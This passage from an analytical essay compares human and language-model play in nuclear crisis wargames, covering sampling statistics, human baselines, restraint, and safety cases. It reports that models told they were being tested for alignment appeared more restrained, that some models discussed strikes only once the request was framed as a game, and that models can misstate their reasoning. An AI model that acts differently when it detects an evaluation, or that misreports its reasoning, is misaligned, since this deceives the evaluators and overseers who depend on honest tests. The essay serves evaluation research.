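Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns with two players, or about 32 decisions, which gives a 77 percent chance of at least one nuclear use. A Cold War game with two teams and three or four moves had six to eight decisions, which gives 24 to 31 percent, near the top of Pauly's interval. The same players, equally willing to fire at each decision, would look more than twice as aggressive in the longer game.

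This is a rough calculation. The 4.5 percent leaves out each game's last turn, so the true rate per decision is probably higher, and it includes some threats to attack cities. Tension also builds over a game, so a constant rate is unrealistic. A Cold War move represented hours of argument and perhaps weeks of events, so it may have offered more opportunity to escalate than one of Payne's turns. The calculation shows that a count per game depends on both the players' willingness and the number of decisions the designers gave them, but it does not show that game length explains the gap.

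#### Games that are not separate draws

The intervals are also too narrow. They assume that each game is a fresh draw, as if someone had picked new players and a new crisis at random every time. Payne's 21 games involved the same three models and seven scenarios that he had written. Games that share a scenario tend to end alike. If $m$ games share each scenario and their outcomes have a correlation $\rho$, the $n$ games carry about as much information as

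$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an average of three games per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, Payne's 21 games would count as between ten and eleven. This formula ignores the repeated use of the same models, which matters more if the aim is to say something about language models in general. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) used 20 models and still warns that they were a chosen panel, from which nobody can calculate the uncertainty about all present and future models.

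League and Dawson make the same point about repetition. Every run of a model shares its biases, so a thousand runs measure its behaviour very precisely without revealing that it is biased. Detecting the bias requires comparing the model with something else, and human play is one candidate.

Pauly's games have a similar weakness. Both nuclear games came from one series, with perhaps the same designers and some of the same players, so a single decision by BETA's designers may explain both cases. No formula can correct for this, because nobody knows how many similar games have never reached an open archive.

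### Are a model's moves the same kind of evidence?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to the comparison itself. They regard a wargame as a way to draw out human judgment under pressure, so its results are "human data". Players bring professional beliefs and tolerances for risk that might never emerge in an interview, and they can examine their own reasoning in the discussion afterward. A game between models therefore provides data about models. Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat such a game as a wargame in the usual sense, because doing so confuses a method for studying people with a search for the best strategy.

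Payne's results don't show how likely a president is to use nuclear weapons. Using wargames to learn about leaders assumes that players resemble them, and the European Leadership Network writes that how people act in wargames better reflects their real counterparts. A human team's refusal to fire is some evidence of what officials would do. A model has no such counterpart, so its refusal is evidence of what that model would do if asked again.

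However, this objection doesn't rule out using human play as a baseline. A comparison needs only a shared task and a shared way of scoring it. A model's moves can be informative because they show how the model behaves, especially if governments plan to use it. League and Dawson accept that games played only by models reveal more about models than about how people would fight a war. They propose widening Panda and Reddie's definition from human cognition to the cognition of whoever makes decisions, because they expect people working with AI to make future decisions.

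Human and AI games also differ in what they reveal about players' reasons. Panda and Reddie argue that much of a game's value lies in how and why players made their decisions. The models left a fuller written record of their reasoning than any Cold War file. The 329 turns in Payne's games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. His prompts required each model to assess the situation, forecast the opponent's move and explain any gap between forecast and action. But League and Dawson warn that models can report their reasoning falsely, and Panda and Reddie add that it is hard to establish why a model behaved as it did. People also misreport their motives, as Pauly suspected Pentagon players did, but those players had others in the room who could contradict them.

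Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model can ever approach a game as a person does. Human players bring grudges, preferences for some colleagues, and gaps in memory. Models also draw on much more information than even a well-informed policy expert, which she sees as a reason against substituting them for people. She also argues that people treat a game as a test of survival, while a model tries to produce the best output for its assigned goal. Her claim about people is too general. Some people who played SIGNAL fired nuclear weapons at random, and MIT's players enjoyed beating the other team. A concern for survival can also lead to nuclear use, as it did for the Chinese commanders who feared for their regime.

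The difference in knowledge makes it hard to replay the old games with AI. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game. The model seems to have reproduced history instead of responding to the game. A model given the SIGMA scenario might likewise have been trained on accounts of how the Vietnam War ended, and perhaps of how the 1964 players behaved. A baseline is more reliable if it comes from a new crisis scenario that neither the people nor the models have encountered.

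### Does the artificiality cancel out?

If a game makes people too bold or too cautious, it might do the same to models, and the comparison would survive even though neither figure matched reality. Let $\theta_H$ and $\theta_M$ be the rates at which people and models would choose nuclear use in a real crisis, and let $b_H$ and $b_M$ be the errors that the game adds. The difference between the rates that a researcher observes is then

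$$(\theta_M + b_M) - (\theta_H + b_H) = (\theta_M - \theta_H) + (b_M - b_H)$$

The artificiality cancels only if $b_M = b_H$, which seems unlikely. A player who proposes a nuclear strike has to face colleagues afterward, and some players refuse even to simulate one. Neither pressure has an obvious equivalent for a model. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar quoted in Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*, suggested that models may not understand stakes as people perceive them. In the earlier inequality for games, that would make $k$, the weight on consequences inside the game, very small. The choice would then depend mainly on $Q$, the satisfaction of winning, which for a model means achieving the goal set in its prompt. This would fit League and Dawson's finding that nuclear use followed an order to win.

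A model may also treat the prompt as fiction. Some models refused to discuss a strike until the question became a game, which suggests that $b_M$ is positive, meaning that the game brings out behaviour that a plain request for advice would not.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, researchers told models that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether their behaviour matches human values. The models then gave less weight to the strategic benefits of war, but the evidence that they gave more weight to civilians was mixed. A model that detects an evaluation could therefore look more restrained than it would be in use. People also behave better when they are observed, but the size of the effect may differ. The paper recommends that evaluators vary what they disclose about a test's purpose, as they would any other feature, and that future studies also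 try realistic cues of deployment. Researchers can do this with models by sending the same crisis once as a game and once as what appears to be a staff officer's request, but they can't make a cabinet believe that a nuclear crisis is real.

#### Comparing reactions

One way around the problem is to compare how people and models react to a change. If the game adds a constant error to a group's behaviour, the error disappears when a researcher subtracts that group's rate in one condition from its rate in another. In the cyber game, nuclear use by human teams rose from zero without an exploit to 21 percent with only an exploit, and researchers could test whether giving models the same exploit raises their rate by a similar amount. The method fails if the error caused by the game's artificiality differs between conditions, for instance if a model takes the exploit as a hint that the designers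 want it to strike.

Lamparth and colleagues have already made this kind of comparison below the nuclear threshold. They varied the accuracy of the AI weapon, the training of its crew, and whether China sought to escalate or keep the status quo. Only China's posture affected the human teams, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both China's posture and the crew's training affected GPT-3.5.

| Player | Actions chosen about as often as by people (of 21) | Responded to the same changes as people? |
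|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | No |
| GPT-4 | 10 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 9 | Yes |

GPT-3.5 thus looks the most human by one measure and the least by the other. The second measure is coarse because it records only whether an effect was statistically significant. With 48 human teams, the researchers may have missed smaller effects of accuracy or training. Still, anyone who calls a model humanlike, or unlike people, needs to specify which behaviour they mean.

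### Should a model copy human restraint?

A baseline describes what people did, but whether a model should do the same depends on what the model is for.

An institute that wants models to stand in for human players needs them to play like people. A model that never used nuclear weapons would be a poor substitute for the Chinese commanders in the Taiwan games. For a government seeking an adviser, though, a faithful imitation of those commanders would be alarming, because three of their seven nuclear decisions led to a strategic exchange. League and Dawson would compare models with people to learn whether models play like humans and, potentially, who makes better decisions in which scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues leave open whether people or models would make fewer errors.

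The second question needs a standard other than human behaviour. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with the solutions that game theory calculates, or with programs trained to play a game optimally. But such a solution is only as good as the payoffs, and someone has to decide how much deaths on the other side count in them. Von Neumann's table left out the welfare of anyone but the two players, and its solution was to strike first.

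There is a strong practical case for restraint. Many of the human players who fired nuclear weapons wrongly expected the opponent to limit its reply, and such a mistake is irreversible. Panda and Reddie think strategists should write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war, partly because models will learn from what they write. Their advice is meant to make both leaders and models more restrained than the existing literature would.

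The objection is that restraint may invite aggression. Deterrence works only if an adversary believes that a state might use its weapons, and Panda and Reddie note that governments therefore publicly overstate their willingness to do so. In the tournament's games without a deadline, the other models learned from GPT-5.2's restraint that they could safely escalate against it, and they won. Restraint was a disadvantage only against a player that exploited it. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, neither side used nuclear weapons.

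That evidence is a weak guide to policy because the game counted lost territory but not lost lives. Also, unlike an arsenal, advice is ordinarily hidden from an adversary, and a president may reject it. But League and Dawson argue that a government could gain an advantage by learning which models its adversary uses and how they behave. An adversary could run a commercially available model through the same crisis a thousand times to find out when it gives way, which nobody can do with a cautious official. It might then push exactly as far as the model's restraint allows. If a model were known to escalate early, an opponent might instead strike first.

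Officials in Cold War games, government employees answering a survey, and experts playing Chinese commanders behaved very differently, so there is no single human standard of restraint. Choosing one group as the norm involves a judgment about how much nuclear risk is acceptable.

### Stress tests and safety cases

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, makes the strongest recent argument against treating good play as evidence that a model is safe. He considers open-ended games in which language models play, invent events, rule on actions or summarise lessons, and argues that no such game should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence that outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Until one exists, he would use these games to stress-test models that influence decisions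 by looking for situations where they fail.

Matlin names five ways such games can go wrong. "Decision laundering" appears to mean that a model's choice gains authority because it comes out of a wargame. "Adjudication opacity" means that it is hard to see why an umpire ruled as it did. "Role collapse" presumably covers Lamparth and colleagues' finding that simulated pacifists and sociopaths made much the same choices. "Escalation-through-adjudication" happens when rulings on outcomes escalate a conflict, as human umpires' rulings have also done, notably in BETA. The fifth is a failure of strategic imagination.

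His central claim is that a game can expose failures but is not itself proof of safety, and the arithmetic supports this. If a model recommends nuclear use in none of $n$ independent runs, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on its rate of doing so is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Showing at that confidence level that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 runs without such a recommendation, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Running a model that many times is feasible, but the runs cover one scenario in one wording, and a real crisis would differ from both. A single recommendation to launch is enough to refute a claim that the model never makes one.

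This asymmetry matters because the worst behaviour may be rare. Nuclear actions were outliers in Rivera and colleagues' simulation, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 more recent models. A model could match the human average and still do something once in five hundred runs that no human team would do. Further training may not rule out such actions, since Lamparth and colleagues point out that it changes the likelihood of a behaviour without guaranteeing it.

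A human baseline matters less in this scheme than in a simple comparison between people and machines. It can show that a model is more willing to use nuclear weapons than people in the same role, which would be a good reason not to let it advise officials. If the model is equally cautious, that would remove one objection to using it. Evaluators would still have to study how officials react to its advice, which a game between models can't show.

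Other writers expect more from AI games or from better tests. RUSI's article argues that prediction is the wrong benchmark and that AI simulations are valuable for mapping the routes by which a crisis could escalate. Schelling defended crisis games in the same way. The routes need to be little more than plausible, since it is useful to know about one that planners had overlooked even if it is improbable. This approach is compatible with Matlin's stress tests as long as nobody treats the number of routes that end in nuclear war as a probability.

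CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that the number of studies benchmarking language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, and calls for a surge in benchmarks designed for competitive strategy and military use. Matlin holds that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in these settings, which leaves room for specialised ones as part of the evidence. The two probably disagree about how much a good score should count towards deploying a system. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* warns that its models' low average scores are not evidence that they are safe for military use.
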